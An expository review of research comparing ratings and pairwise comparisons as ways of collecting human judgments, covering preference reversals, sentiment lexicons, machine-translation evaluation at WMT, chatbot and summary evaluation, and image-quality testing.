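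Max Bazerman, a co-author of the 1999 review, explains reversals that involve fairness differently. In a 1992 experiment he ran with George Loewenstein and Sally White, people considered settlements of a dispute with a neighbour. When they compared two settlements, 75% preferred $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour to $500 each. When they rated settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. Bazerman and two other co-authors later argued that separate evaluation favours what people want, in this case equal treatment, and joint evaluation favours what they think they should consider, in this case the money.

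If Bazerman is right, comparisons produce more deliberate judgments. But Hsee and colleagues point out that it is often hard to say in advance which attribute people want and which they think they should consider. Bazerman's theory also doesn't explain why telling people the range of an attribute can remove a reversal. More deliberate judgments are also not always better. Hsee notes that how full an ice cream cup looks should not affect its price, whereas fairness is a legitimate reason to turn down a job. A comparison that makes people ignore fairness in favour of money does not clearly correct a mistake.

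*On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (Conversable Economist, 2018) reviews an article about these reversals by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. He argues that neither joint nor separate evaluation is reliable. People who see one option may overlook something important because they can't judge it, and people who see two may give too much weight to a difference that will hardly affect them. A seller can exploit either weakness by choosing what customers see together. Sunstein thinks the right method depends on the purpose of the judgment.

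People who use chatbots usually see one answer at a time, so ratings of single answers are closer to their experience, which matters when the aim is to predict how satisfied they will be. Comparison may help when the aim is to find the more accurate answer, because a judge who sees two answers give different dates for the same event knows that at least one is wrong.

### Telling different weights from noise

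When ratings and comparisons disagree about a pair, the cause may be noise or a difference in weights. Averaging over many judges helps to tell them apart. Suppose each score in the dictionary example also has a random error with a standard deviation of 4. In one version, judges use the same weights in both formats, so the true values are always 6.5 and 5.2. In the other, the weights differ as before. The chance that the two formats name opposite winners is then:

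| Scores averaged for each dictionary | Same weights | Different weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% |
| 100 | 2% | 99% |

With one score per dictionary in each format, it is almost impossible to tell whether the formats disagree because of noise or because of different weights. With 100 scores per dictionary in each format, noise almost never makes them disagree, while different weights almost always do.

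Different weights also make disagreements between the two formats lean in one direction, but so can noisier ratings. Suppose a proportion p of judges favour item A in comparisons, a proportion q favour A in ratings, and the errors in the two formats are independent. Comparisons favour A and ratings favour B in p(1 − q) of cases, and the opposite happens in q(1 − p). The difference is p − q, so the disagreements are lopsided whenever p and q differ. If p is 80% and noise in the ratings lowers q to 60%, the first kind of disagreement occurs in 32% of cases and the second in 12%, although most judges favour A in both formats. A majority for A in one format and for B in the other is a clear sign of different weights.

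Finally, if judges weight features differently when rating than when comparing, disagreements between the two methods should depend on the items' features. For example, ratings might favour denser chatbot answers while comparisons favour more accurate ones, or a language model might give more weight to superficial features when it compares two answers than when it scores each one. Datasets of chatbot answers often have too few judgments per pair to test any single pair, but researchers can pool all the pairs in which one answer is denser and the other more accurate. If the denser answer gets the higher rating in most of these pairs but loses most of the direct comparisons, noise is a poor explanation for the disagreement.

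## Sentiment words and machine translations

Researchers who build language software need huge numbers of judgments about words and sentences, so they want the format that gives reliable scores with the least work. They use some of these judgments to build sentiment lexicons, which score words by how positive or negative they are. In *Best–Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) built the same lexicon twice, once from ratings and once from choices.

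Their list had 3,207 English terms. About half were single words, and the rest were short phrases containing a negator ("never"), a modal verb ("might") or an adverb of degree ("very"). For the first version, 20 online workers rated each term from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive).

### Five pairs from one answer

Comparing every possible pair of terms would have taken more than five million choices. Kiritchenko and Mohammad instead used best–worst scaling, the method Lee and colleagues applied to values. The worker sees four terms and picks the most positive and the most negative. A worker who sees "delight", "okay", "chore" and "disaster" and picks "delight" and "disaster" has ranked "delight" above the other three, and both "okay" and "chore" above "disaster". This gives the order of five of the six pairs, all except "okay" and "chore".

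Each term appeared in eight different sets of four, and ten workers judged each set. The term's score is

score = (times picked as most positive − times picked as most negative) / times shown

A term picked as most positive in 40 of its 80 appearances and as most negative in 8 of them gets a score of 0.40. Like other scores from comparisons, this one is relative, so a score of 0 doesn't mean a term is neutral.

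Both versions used 64,140 answers. Best–worst scaling had a split-half reliability of 0.98, compared with 0.95 for ratings, and it reached 0.95 with only 30% as many answers. The difference was much larger for some phrases, especially positive ones that contain a negator, such as "not hurt" and "nothing wrong".

Equal numbers of answers did not mean equal amounts of work, however. A best–worst answer requires a worker to consider four terms, so workers saw each term four times as often as in the rating task. Kiritchenko and Mohammad point out that a rater also has to think about other terms, since "good" should score higher than "okay", and they did not try to measure the effort. The general form of the Spearman–Brown formula gives a rough idea of how much the extra viewings matter. If four times as many people rate each term, a reliability of r should rise to 4r/(1 + 3r):

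| Terms | Best–worst choices | Ratings | Four times as many ratings (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,207 terms | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Single words | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Phrases with an adverb of degree | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Phrases with a modal verb | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Negative phrases with a negator | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Positive phrases with a negator | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.45 |

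In every row but the last, the estimate is close to the figure for best–worst choices, so most of the advantage of best–worst scaling could come from showing each term more often. The method may still save time with short terms. It needs 30% as many answers as rating does, so it is faster as long as one answer takes less than about 3.3 times as long as a rating. It may not be faster for essays or long chatbot responses, because each answer would require reading four of them.

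The two sets of scores for the 83 positive phrases with a negator had a correlation of −0.05. If both formats measured the same thing, their split-half figures imply that the correlation should have been about 0.5, even with the noise in the ratings. Noise therefore doesn't fully explain the result, and extra viewings don't explain it. People may react differently to "nothing wrong" when they see it alone and when they see it beside three other terms. The high reliability of the choices doesn't show which reaction is the better measure of sentiment.

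The raters were also inconsistent with themselves. When workers saw 180 of the terms a second time, minutes to days later, they changed 37% of their ratings, by an average of 1.27 points, and they changed more after longer gaps. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not repeat any best–worst questions, so there is no equivalent figure for choices. Later that year, *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) extended the best–worst method from words and phrases to whole tweets.

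### Students judge 400 pairs of translations

Translations are longer and can be good or bad in several ways at once. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) wanted to train a translation system on people's judgments. They suspected that an earlier attempt had failed because the five-star ratings it used, from users of an online shop, were too unreliable.

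They took 400 German sentences from TED talks and translated each into English with two systems. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations separately from 1 to 5. Another 14 chose between the two translations of each sentence and could answer "no preference". Both groups judged a quarter of the material twice. The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alphas:

| | Ratings | Comparisons |
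|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Between raters, after normalising each rater's scores | 0.28 | – |
| Between the most consistent raters | 0.51 (8 raters) | 0.39 (5 raters) |
| Between raters, without the most disputed items | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Same rater, asked twice | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Normalising subtracts each student's average from their scores, as researchers who study values often do, and then divides by the standard deviation of that student's scores, so that every student's scores are equally spread out. A choice between two translations can't be normalised this way, because it contains no information about how high or how widely spread a student's scores would be. It also has no offset to remove, so normalising gives ratings an advantage that comparisons already have. Normalising can't remove differences in taste from either format, such as one student caring more about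 fluency and another about accuracy.

The first row is therefore surprising, because agreement was almost the same for comparisons and raw ratings even though only the raw ratings had offsets. The researchers had also chosen pairs of translations that differed as much as possible on an automatic measure of quality, which should have made the comparisons easier. One explanation they suggest is that a comparison gives judges more to disagree about, especially when both translations contain errors.

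The larger gap after filtering, 0.51 against 0.39, is weak evidence for ratings. Kreutzer and colleagues used different self-agreement cutoffs, dropping students below 0.49 for ratings and below 0.66 for comparisons, and only a few students remained in each group. When they dropped disputed translations instead of inconsistent students, comparisons scored slightly higher. The higher self-agreement for comparisons could also be due to chance (p = 0.16). The alphas are not strictly comparable either, because ratings used a five-point scale while comparisons had only three options (a win for either translation, or a tie).

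The students found comparing slightly easier than rating, with average scores of 5.69 and 4.8 on a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy). Raters had trouble weighing different kinds of error against each other and judging long sentences with few but serious errors. Those who compared had trouble when the two translations were similar or equally bad.

Kreutzer and colleagues also trained reward models on both kinds of judgment, and the models trained on ratings were better. Few researchers followed up on reliability. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) notes that well-known projects had since trained summarisers and language models on pairwise preferences without evaluating how reliable the preferences were.

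### From rankings to scores at WMT

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has changed formats several times. Every year it invites research groups to translate the same texts, and people judge the results:

| Years | What the judges do |
|---|---|
| 2006 | Score fluency and accuracy of meaning from 1 to 5 |
| 2007–2016 | Rank up to five translations of a sentence, with ties allowed |
| 2017–2023 | Score one translation at a time from 0 to 100 |
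| 2024–2025 | Mark the errors in one translation, then score it from 0 to 100 |
| 2026 | Mark errors and give scores with three translations on the screen |

The dates are for the main method, and the organisers often tried others alongside it. According to *Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), they first switched to ranking because judges agreed more with each other and with themselves when ranking than when using five-point scales.

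150 judges spent a total of 39 days producing 32,499 rankings for the 2016 conference, according to *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016). Each ranking of five translations gives ten pairs. Systems often produced identical translations, so one ranking could cover more than five systems, and the total came to 569,287 pairs. A statistical model called TrueSkill, which serves the same purpose as the Bradley–Terry model, used these pairs to rank the systems.

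Besides being costly, rankings could not show how close the best system's output was to a perfect translation. They could also be unfair, because a system that happened to appear beside strong competitors lost more often than one beside weak competitors.

The organisers therefore tried direct scores in 2016, alongside the official rankings. Graham (2016), in *Direct Assessment*, reported that the two methods' results for whole systems correlated at 0.92 to 0.997 across seven language pairs. She estimated that scoring would take half as long as ranking, even on cautious assumptions. Judges could score translations into English by comparing them with a reference translation, so they didn't need to know the source language. This meant the organisers could hire crowd workers instead of relying on researchers. The following year WMT made direct scores its main method.

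These correlations apply only to whole-system results averaged over hundreds of judgments, so they do not show that a single score is as reliable as a single ranking. The 2017 change was based on cost and the desire for absolute scores, and it did not overturn the earlier finding that judges agreed more on rankings.

Direct scores were supposed to stop a system's result from depending on its competitors. In *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, Knowles (2021) showed that normalising each judge's scores brought the problem back. Suppose a judge scores four translations 25, 50, 50 and 75. Each 50 is average, so it becomes 0. If the judge's scores are 0, 25, 50 and 75, the 50 becomes 0.39, and if they are 25, 50, 75 and 100, it becomes −0.39. The judge gives the translation 50 in all three cases, but its normalised score is higher when the other translations are worse.

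At WMT, different judges scored different translations, so a judge's low average could come from strictness or from a batch of bad translations. Normalising treats a low average as strictness in both cases. In simulations based on WMT's data, Knowles found that including one very good or very bad system could change the order of the others. Kreutzer and colleagues' study avoided this problem because its students all judged the same translations.

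The scores also had a validity problem. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) had professionals evaluate translations using a framework called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). They marked each error, its type and whether it was major or minor, and a formula turned the errors into a score. Crowd workers' scores correlated weakly with the MQM scores, and the professionals clearly preferred human translations to machine translations that the crowd had ranked as high or higher. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports agreement between MQM annotators of 0.584 for English–German and 0.412 for Chinese–English, significantly better than for direct scores. The high correlation between rankings and direct scores in 2016 could not have revealed the validity problem, because people can overlook the same errors in both formats.

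### Marking errors in two translations at once

MQM annotators normally see one translation at a time. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) tested whether annotators would do better with two side by side. This separates the effect of seeing both translations from the effect of choosing between them instead of scoring them, two things that changed together in Kreutzer and colleagues' study.

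Professional translators judged news texts in three ways. They marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, or looked at two translations and simply chose, with five options from "much better" on one side to "much better" on the other. For each text, the same three people did all three tasks. Song and colleagues picked five pairs of systems in each of two language pairs, with both systems in a pair of similar quality, so the differences were hard to detect. They then converted all the results into wins and ties before computing alpha:

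| | One at a time, errors marked | Side by side, errors marked | Side by side, choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese–English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English–German | 7% | 12% | 16% |

Agreement was little higher for plain choices between two translations than for scores from translations seen one at a time. The clearest gain came from marking errors in two translations side by side, and only for English–German. Song and colleagues suggest that marking errors makes the decision clearer, whereas someone who only chooses has to weigh accuracy, style and everything else in one step. Kreutzer and colleagues' students had a similar difficulty with ratings.

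Annotators marked errors much more consistently when they saw both translations together. When two Chinese–English translations contained the same error, annotators marked it the same way in both 27% of the time if they saw them separately and 68% of the time if they saw them together. For English–German, the figures were 45% and 79%. This helps explain the ties. If an annotator spots a shared error in only one translation, the other wins even though it contains the same error.

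The layout may not explain all of the improvement. Consistency also rose between translations that never appeared together, from 27% to 47% for Chinese–English and from 46% to 64% for English–German. Song and colleagues think working side by side sharpened the annotators' standards. But Google collected the one-at-a-time annotations in 2023 for another purpose, while the side-by-side annotations date from 2024. By then, the annotators may have become more experienced or already seen the same texts.

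All three methods gave the same winner in nine of the ten pairs of systems. In the tenth, plain choices favored the other system, by a margin that could be due to chance. In Song and colleagues' significance tests, plain choices showed a statistically significant difference (p < 0.05) in eight of the ten pairs, while each method of marking errors did so in six. These results run against their warning that plain choices may miss subtle differences because they produce so many ties. Plain choices also cost about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time. For a researcher who only needs to know which system is better, they were the more sensitive method here, even though individual judges agreed only slightly more often. However, they can't show what is wrong with a translation.

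### Scores given side by side

WMT's newest method combines a side-by-side view with absolute scores. Annotators see three translations of the same document, mark major and minor errors in each, and score each from 0 to 100 (WMT, 2026, instructions for automatic scoring systems). In its plans for the year, WMT (2026) called the move to this "contrastive" evaluation one of the largest changes.

Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, tested the method on English–Japanese translations by nine machine systems and a human. Professional translators saw one, two, three or four translations at a time. The study measures disagreement as the average gap between two scores for the same translation:

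| Translations on screen | Seconds per paragraph | Gap between two annotators | Gap between one annotator's two scores | Errors marked per paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 54 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 1.6 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing annotators three translations at once, which cut the time per translated paragraph by 31% and gave the smallest gap between annotators. This saves time because annotators don't have to read the original again for each translation. But they also marked fewer errors, and the time per marked error fell by only 13%, so part of the saving may come from less thorough work.

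The improvement in agreement is also less certain than it looks. The average scores of the best and worst systems were 19 points apart when annotators saw three translations at once, compared with 22 when they saw one at a time. Scores that are closer together produce smaller gaps between annotators, even if the annotators are no better at telling good translations from bad. Individual annotators were also no more self-consistent when they saw three translations than when they saw one.

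Better instructions helped almost as much as the extra translations. In a separate test with one translation at a time, the researchers replaced WMT's earlier instructions with a tutorial and a scale that described each range of scores, such as 45 to 60% for "usable only after substantial revision". The gap between annotators fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points, compared with a three-point improvement from showing three translations. Hsee's students likewise gave more informative ratings once they knew the range of scores on an unfamiliar exam.

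When translations were scored side by side, one shown with stronger translations lost about half a point on average. This could bring back some of the unfairness of the old rankings, but the effect is small, and choosing at random which translations appear together spreads the loss across systems. The order of the systems stayed much the same however many translations annotators saw at once. The human translation did move, from fifth when they saw one at a time to third when they saw three or four, but with only 97 paragraphs, that could be chance.

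## Conversations and other generated text

Some of a chatbot's worst faults, such as asking "Do you have any pets?" four times in one conversation, don't show in any single reply. Conversations also vary more than translations. Two people who test the same chatbot say different things and get different replies, so they may disagree about its quality only because they had different conversations.

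In the late 2010s, researchers mostly judged chatbots in two ways. Some had people compare two possible replies to the same message, which was cheap but couldn't show whether a chatbot repeated itself over a conversation. Others had people chat with one chatbot and then rate it, usually from 1 to 4 or 1 to 5. Li, Weston and Roller (2019), in *ACUTE-EVAL*, objected that these ratings vary from person to person and depend on which chatbot someone tries first, much as judgments of a tone depend on the previous tone. Ratings from different papers were therefore hard to compare, and anyone who wanted to compare a new chatbot with older ones had to pay people to rate the older ones again.

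Their alternative, also called ACUTE-Eval, has a judge read two finished conversations side by side, each between a chatbot and a person. The chatbots' lines are highlighted and the people's are grey. The judge must pick one chatbot. Researchers can save the conversations and compare them with a new chatbot's years later.

Li and her co-authors chose their questions by testing 13 wordings on judges who compared a human speaker with a weak chatbot. When they asked "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?", 87.5% of judges picked the same speaker. When they asked which speaker was more boring, only 69.6% did. They used about 20 answers per wording and one hand-picked pair of conversations for each of two tasks, so a single judge could account for a gap of five percentage points between wordings.

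Earlier papers had published ratings for many of the same chatbots. Across the 25 pairings that had both ratings and ACUTE-Eval results, ACUTE-Eval found 17 significant differences and ratings found 15. But for how engaging the chatbots were in one set of conversations, ratings found significant differences in five of nine pairs and ACUTE-Eval in only three.

Li and colleagues got significant results more often, nine out of nine on that question, when judges compared "self-chats", in which a chatbot talks to itself. Self-chats are also cheaper because nobody has to talk to the chatbot. But one chatbot's self-chats quickly turned to nonsense, a fault its users would never have seen, and it fell from fourth of seven chatbots to last. The evidence that ACUTE-Eval saves annotation time comes from one closely matched pair of chatbots, which both versions of ACUTE-Eval could distinguish and ratings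 could not.

### Five ways to judge the same chatbots

Facebook adopted ACUTE-Eval as the main test of its chatbot BlenderBot, according to *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020). Two years later, a group that included two of ACUTE-Eval's creators found that its advantage depended on which chatbots they compared. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, tested five methods:

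- **Comparing replies:** a person chats, sees replies from two models at every turn and picks one, and the conversation continues from there.
- **Comparing conversations:** the judge uses ACUTE-Eval on conversations between people and chatbots.
- **Comparing self-chats:** the judge uses ACUTE-Eval on self-chats.
- **Marking replies:** a person chats with one model and marks whether each reply is engaging, human-like or interesting.
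- **Rating conversations:** the same person rates the model from 1 to 5 at the end.

They compared the standard BlenderBot, which has 2.7 billion parameters, with three variants. The first was free to give short replies, whereas the standard model had a minimum length. The second had been trained only on Reddit posts and not on conversations. The third had only 90 million parameters. Judges said which model they would prefer to talk to, which seemed more human and which was more interesting, or rated each model on these qualities. The table gives the standard model's win rate, averaged over the three questions:

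| | Against shorter replies | Against Reddit training only | Against the small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing replies | 79% | 90% | 53% |
| Comparing conversations | 80% | 61% | 59% |
| Comparing self-chats | 79% | 64% | 56% |
| Marking replies | 56% | 62% | 55% |
| Rating conversations | 61% | 71% | 63% |

For the single-model methods, Smith and his co-authors calculated how often the standard model would score higher than its rival if they drew ratings of each at random. The figures for comparing replies are not directly comparable with the rest, because the winner of a conversation is the model that won most of its replies. Against the variant with shorter replies, the standard model won 68% of individual replies. A model that wins each of five replies with that probability would win most of them 81% of the time, so counting majorities accounts for the higher figure.

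The number of judgments needed for a significant result is a fairer measure. These are rough estimates, calculated from the published averages, of how many judgments would give an 80% chance of a significant difference on a typical question:

| | Against shorter replies | Against Reddit training only | Against the small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices between replies | 60 | 20 | 1,800 |
| Choices between conversations | 20 | 160 | 260 |
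| Ratings of conversations, both models | 380 | 40 | 230 |

The model trained only on Reddit often gave replies that made little sense in context. A person in the conversation notices this at once, especially with a sensible reply next to it, but someone reading another person's conversation can miss it. Asked which speaker sounded more human, judges who compared whole conversations favoured the standard model only 54% of the time, while those who compared replies favoured it 93% of the time.

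Differences in reply length build up over a conversation and are easy to see when two conversations are side by side. People who talked to one model at a time barely noticed them. Similarly, in Hsee's study of music dictionaries, the number of entries mattered much more to people who saw both dictionaries. Smith and colleagues assumed that the standard model was better and treated a higher win rate for it as a sign of a better evaluation method. That assumption is doubtful for length, because someone who chats with one model at a time may not care how long its replies are.

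The large and small models did not differ in output length or training data, so judges who saw the two together had no obvious difference to go on. Ratings of whole conversations did slightly better than comparisons here, perhaps because small differences in quality add up over a conversation. The first replies were misleading, since the large model won less than a third of them, apparently because it said "Hi" or "Hello" less often.

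The methods also differ in how much work they take. For each pair of models and each question, Smith and his co-authors collected an average of 231 choices between replies in 5.7 hours, and 324 choices between conversations in 6.0 hours. The single-model methods took 4.4 hours per model and covered all three questions at once, with an average of 411 marked replies and 68 final ratings. Testing all three pairs on all three questions took about 52 hours for comparing replies, 54 for comparing conversations and 18 for both single-model methods together.

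Ratings were less stable, however. Scores depended so much on the day that the researchers had to test all four models at the same time. Across 45-minute blocks of work, the win rate from final ratings had a standard deviation of 14 to 16 percentage points, versus 6 to 9 for comparisons of self-chats. Final ratings also depended more on the last few replies than on earlier ones, so a chatbot that started badly could recover. The researchers acknowledge that three pairs of models are too few to establish general rules, but the results show that no single method is always the most sensitive.

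### Testing the raters with a bad chatbot

Ratings may be unreliable because raters are careless rather than because of the format. In one major chatbot competition, so many live conversations were senseless or offensive that the organisers discarded the results. Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, tried to make human evaluation more reliable while still using ratings.

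Each of their online workers chatted with six chatbots and rated each conversation on seven statements, such as "The conversation with the chatbot was interesting," using a slider from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree." One chatbot was deliberately bad and gave random replies with some words swapped for words from other conversations. The researchers kept a worker's ratings only if they were significantly lower for the bad chatbot than for the others. Workers who gave everything a high score or clicked at random failed this test.

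In the first round, 173 of 249 workers passed, as did 139 of 248 in a repeat with the same design. Agreement between two workers was close to random among those who failed, while the most common correlations among those who passed were between 0.6 and 0.7. The ten chatbots' average scores correlated at 0.969 between the two rounds. Each round cost less than $250.

Normalising each worker's scores made little difference. The correlation was already 0.959 without it, so differences in strictness between raters were not the main problem. The high correlation is also partly due to averaging around 100 conversations per chatbot and to the wide range of quality, from 29 to 52 points out of 100 in the first round. Decisions about individual pairs were less repeatable, with the two rounds agreeing on which chatbot, if either, was significantly better for 82% of pairs.

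Ji and colleagues did not test comparisons, so their results don't show that ratings are better. But the results weaken one argument for ACUTE-Eval, that researchers can easily catch careless judges with a comparison that has an obvious answer, whereas a rating has no right answer to check. Asking raters to score the bad chatbot is an equally obvious test of whether they are paying attention.

### Evaluations of newer chatbots

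The chatbots in these experiments are obsolete, but some newer models still get worse over a conversation. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) used both ratings and turn-by-turn choices, and included a language model as an extra judge. The judge's ratings of model-written replies fell as the conversations went on, while those of human-written replies stayed steady.

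Researchers still use both formats. In *HEART* (2026), people made 42,000 comparisons between replies by humans and by 16 language models in emotional conversations, with a kappa of 0.673. In *Clarify User Expertise* (2026), people and a language model rated conversations from 1 to 5, and the agreement between them was 0.74 to 0.85. The second result is higher, but it was measured with Gwet's AC2, which gives partial credit for near misses, and the people's scores were combined first. Comparing the two results is therefore weak evidence about which format is more reliable.

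Language models now also compare whole conversations. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) used GPT-4o to make 50,000 choices between conversations in which one person tried to support another. Software picked the pairs adaptively, a practice that exaggerated reliability when it was used to mark essays.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) repeats the common view that judges often agree more when they compare items than when they rate them, because comparing is simpler. Experiments on short texts test this view better than separate studies of chatbots do, because those who rate and those who compare can judge exactly the same items.

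### Short texts and summaries

Belz and Kow (2010), in *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation*, used three kinds of computer-generated text: Wikipedia introductions in which software had chosen how to refer to people, weather forecasts for oil rigs, and descriptions of pictures. One group rated each text. Another saw two texts and moved a slider towards the better one, further if the preference was stronger. The table shows how many pairs of systems each method could tell apart:

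| | Ratings | Comparisons | Judging tasks (ratings, comparisons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, clarity | 19 of 45 | 26 of 45 | 300, 300 |
| Wikipedia, fluency | 27 of 45 | 24 of 45 | 300, 300 |
| Forecasts, clarity | 24 of 55 | 34 of 55 | 484, 1,210 |
| Forecasts, readability | 23 of 55 | 32 of 55 | 484, 1,210 |
| Pictures, clarity | 7 of 28 | 19 of 28 | 896, 3,136 |
| Pictures, fluency | 15 of 28 | 22 of 28 | 896, 3,136 |

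Comparisons did better in five of the six rows, but in four of those they also had far more data. For the pictures, Belz and Kow's statistics imply that differences between systems explain about 5% of the variation in clarity scores in both formats. For fluency, the figures are 12% with ratings and 9% with comparisons. The extra judgments could therefore account for most of the advantage. In the Wikipedia test, which had equal numbers of judgments in each format, comparisons were slightly worse for fluency but substantially better for clarity. Agreement between judges on clarity (Kendall's W) rose from 0.54 with ratings to 0.72 with comparisons, and judges were also more consistent with themselves.

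How researchers ask the questions can matter more than whether they ask for ratings or comparisons. Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018) had people judge 100 outputs from each of three systems that turn data into sentences. In one version, people scored sentences from 1 to 6. In another, they gave each sentence a number relative to a reference sentence, so that one twice as good got twice the number. The third version, RankME, added a ranking of the systems' sentences. For overall quality, the intraclass correlations, which measure agreement between raters, were 0.41, 0.60 and 0.68, so most of the improvement came from changing the scale. When people judged quality, naturalness and informativeness together instead of in separate tasks, the correlation for six-point quality ratings was only 0.02.

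Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, tested similar scales on single chatbot replies, with 40 people per method. For readability, consistency was 0.75 for six-point ratings, 0.75 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 when people scored replies relative to a human reply set at 100. People using the human reply as a reference may have agreed more because they gave numbers near 100 for both readability and coherence, without separating the two. Their scores for these qualities had a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.1 for six-point ratings.

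The best format can also depend on which quality is being judged. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, collected five summaries of each of 100 news articles and had people either rate them from 1 to 7 or rank all five:

| | Krippendorff's alpha | Split-half reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence, rated | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| Coherence, ranked | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Repetition, rated | 0.27 | 0.95 |
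| Repetition, ranked | 0.18 | 0.91 |

Most of the summaries repeated nothing, and raters could give them all a 7. Ranking did not allow ties, so people had to put equally good summaries in some order, and different people chose different orders. For coherence, which varied more, ranking was more reliable and took less working time to reach a given accuracy.

Steen and Markert also found that common significance tests can produce false results in either format if a few people do most of the judging. These tests treat every judgment as independent, but someone who likes one system's style will favour it across summaries. In simulations where all the systems were equally good and three people judged everything, the usual tests found a "significant" difference about 40% of the time instead of the expected 5%. For comparing systems on a fixed budget, it was better to collect one judgment on each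 of many summaries than several on each of a few.

ACUTE-Eval can have the same problem when researchers reuse conversations. Twenty conversations with each of two chatbots make 400 possible pairs, but if one chatbot's 20 conversations happened to go badly, all 400 choices will count against it.

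## Image and video quality

Engineers who compress images and video need to know how much loss of quality viewers will notice, and for decades they have asked panels of viewers to judge it. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, publishes the standard procedures, BT.500 for television pictures and P.910 for multimedia. Most panels give ratings, and engineers call the average rating the mean opinion score (MOS).

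In the simplest procedure, absolute category rating, a viewer sees one image or video and rates it on a scale of excellent (5), good, fair, poor or bad (1). Researchers often include the undamaged original without labelling it, then subtract each viewer's score for the compressed version from the same viewer's score for the original. This cancels the viewer's strictness and any dislike of the scene itself. In double-stimulus procedures, viewers see both the original and the compressed version, and rate either both versions or how annoying the damage is. In paired comparison, they see two versions of the same scene and pick the better one.

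Panels start with a few practice trials and see the material in random order, in sessions of no more than about 30 minutes. BT.500 also drops a viewer as unreliable when more than 5% of their scores are over two standard deviations from the panel's average and those scores are split fairly evenly between high and low. This removes erratic viewers but keeps strict ones, whose unusual scores are nearly all low.

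*Evaluation of Sampling Algorithms for a Pairwise Subjective Assessment Methodology* (2023) calls ratings the most popular method but cites several studies in which paired comparison measured small differences more accurately.

### Four methods on the same photographs

*Comparison of four subjective methods for image quality assessment* (Mantiuk, Tomaszewska and Mantiuk, 2012) is one of the most detailed tests. The researchers made six altered versions of each of ten photographs, three with increasing compression and three with increasing sharpening. Separate groups of people judged them by four methods: rating one image at a time, rating an original and an altered version shown one after the other, choosing the better of two images, and marking on a sliding scale how much better one image was. Each person repeated the test on three different days.

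The table gives the number of repeats needed for an 80% chance of detecting a typical difference in one photograph, and the number of photographs that most people could get through in half an hour:

| | Light or medium compression | Medium or heavy compression | Photographs per half hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating one image | 38 | 66 | 32 |
| Rating two images | 27 | 36 | 17 |
| Choosing the better image | 26 | 29 | 63 |
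| Marking the difference | 26 | 48 | 40 |

By these figures, choosing takes about a third as long as rating single images for the first difference and less than a quarter as long for the second. Marking the size of the difference took longer than choosing and was no more sensitive.

However, one repeat involves more judgments of each image in choosing than in rating. A rater scores each image once, while a chooser sorts all seven versions of a photograph, including the original, by comparing pairs that software picks. Sorting seven images takes at least 12 choices on average, so each image appears in three or four of them. Some of the extra sensitivity therefore comes from the extra judgments. The time figures account for this, but they favour choosing because each rated image stayed on screen for a fixed three seconds, while choosers could answer immediately. The groups were also small,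 with 17 people for each rating method and 11 for each of the other methods.

An earlier study of image quality reported that the standard deviation of scores was a quarter as large with pairwise comparisons as with ratings. Mantiuk and colleagues found a much smaller advantage, and suspect that the results differ because the studies used different measures. A method that gives all images similar scores has a small standard deviation even if it separates good images from bad ones poorly. Mantiuk and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing the difference between two scores by the standard deviation.

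Mantiuk and colleagues found that all four methods they tested put the images in almost the same order. None could distinguish versions that looked the same. For one photograph of sailing boats, detecting the difference between light and medium compression would have taken about 2,100 repeats with ratings and 2,700 with pairwise choices. They add that ratings may become the more efficient method when differences are easier to see.

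### Do the two formats measure the same thing?

Ratings and pairwise comparisons can put images in the same order but give different gaps between them. Zerman, Hulusic and colleagues (2018) compared the gaps in *The Relation Between MOS and Pairwise Comparisons*, using 60 compressed videos made from five scenes. Fifteen viewers rated each video from 0 to 100 beside its original, and another 15 chose between versions of the same scene. The researchers turned the choices into scores with Thurstone's model.

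The scores computed from pairwise choices correlated at 0.93 with the mean opinion scores. Counting each video's wins instead, with missing pairs filled in by a rule of thumb, lowered the correlation to 0.80. Ratings and pairwise comparisons can therefore disagree because of the analysis as well as the viewers.

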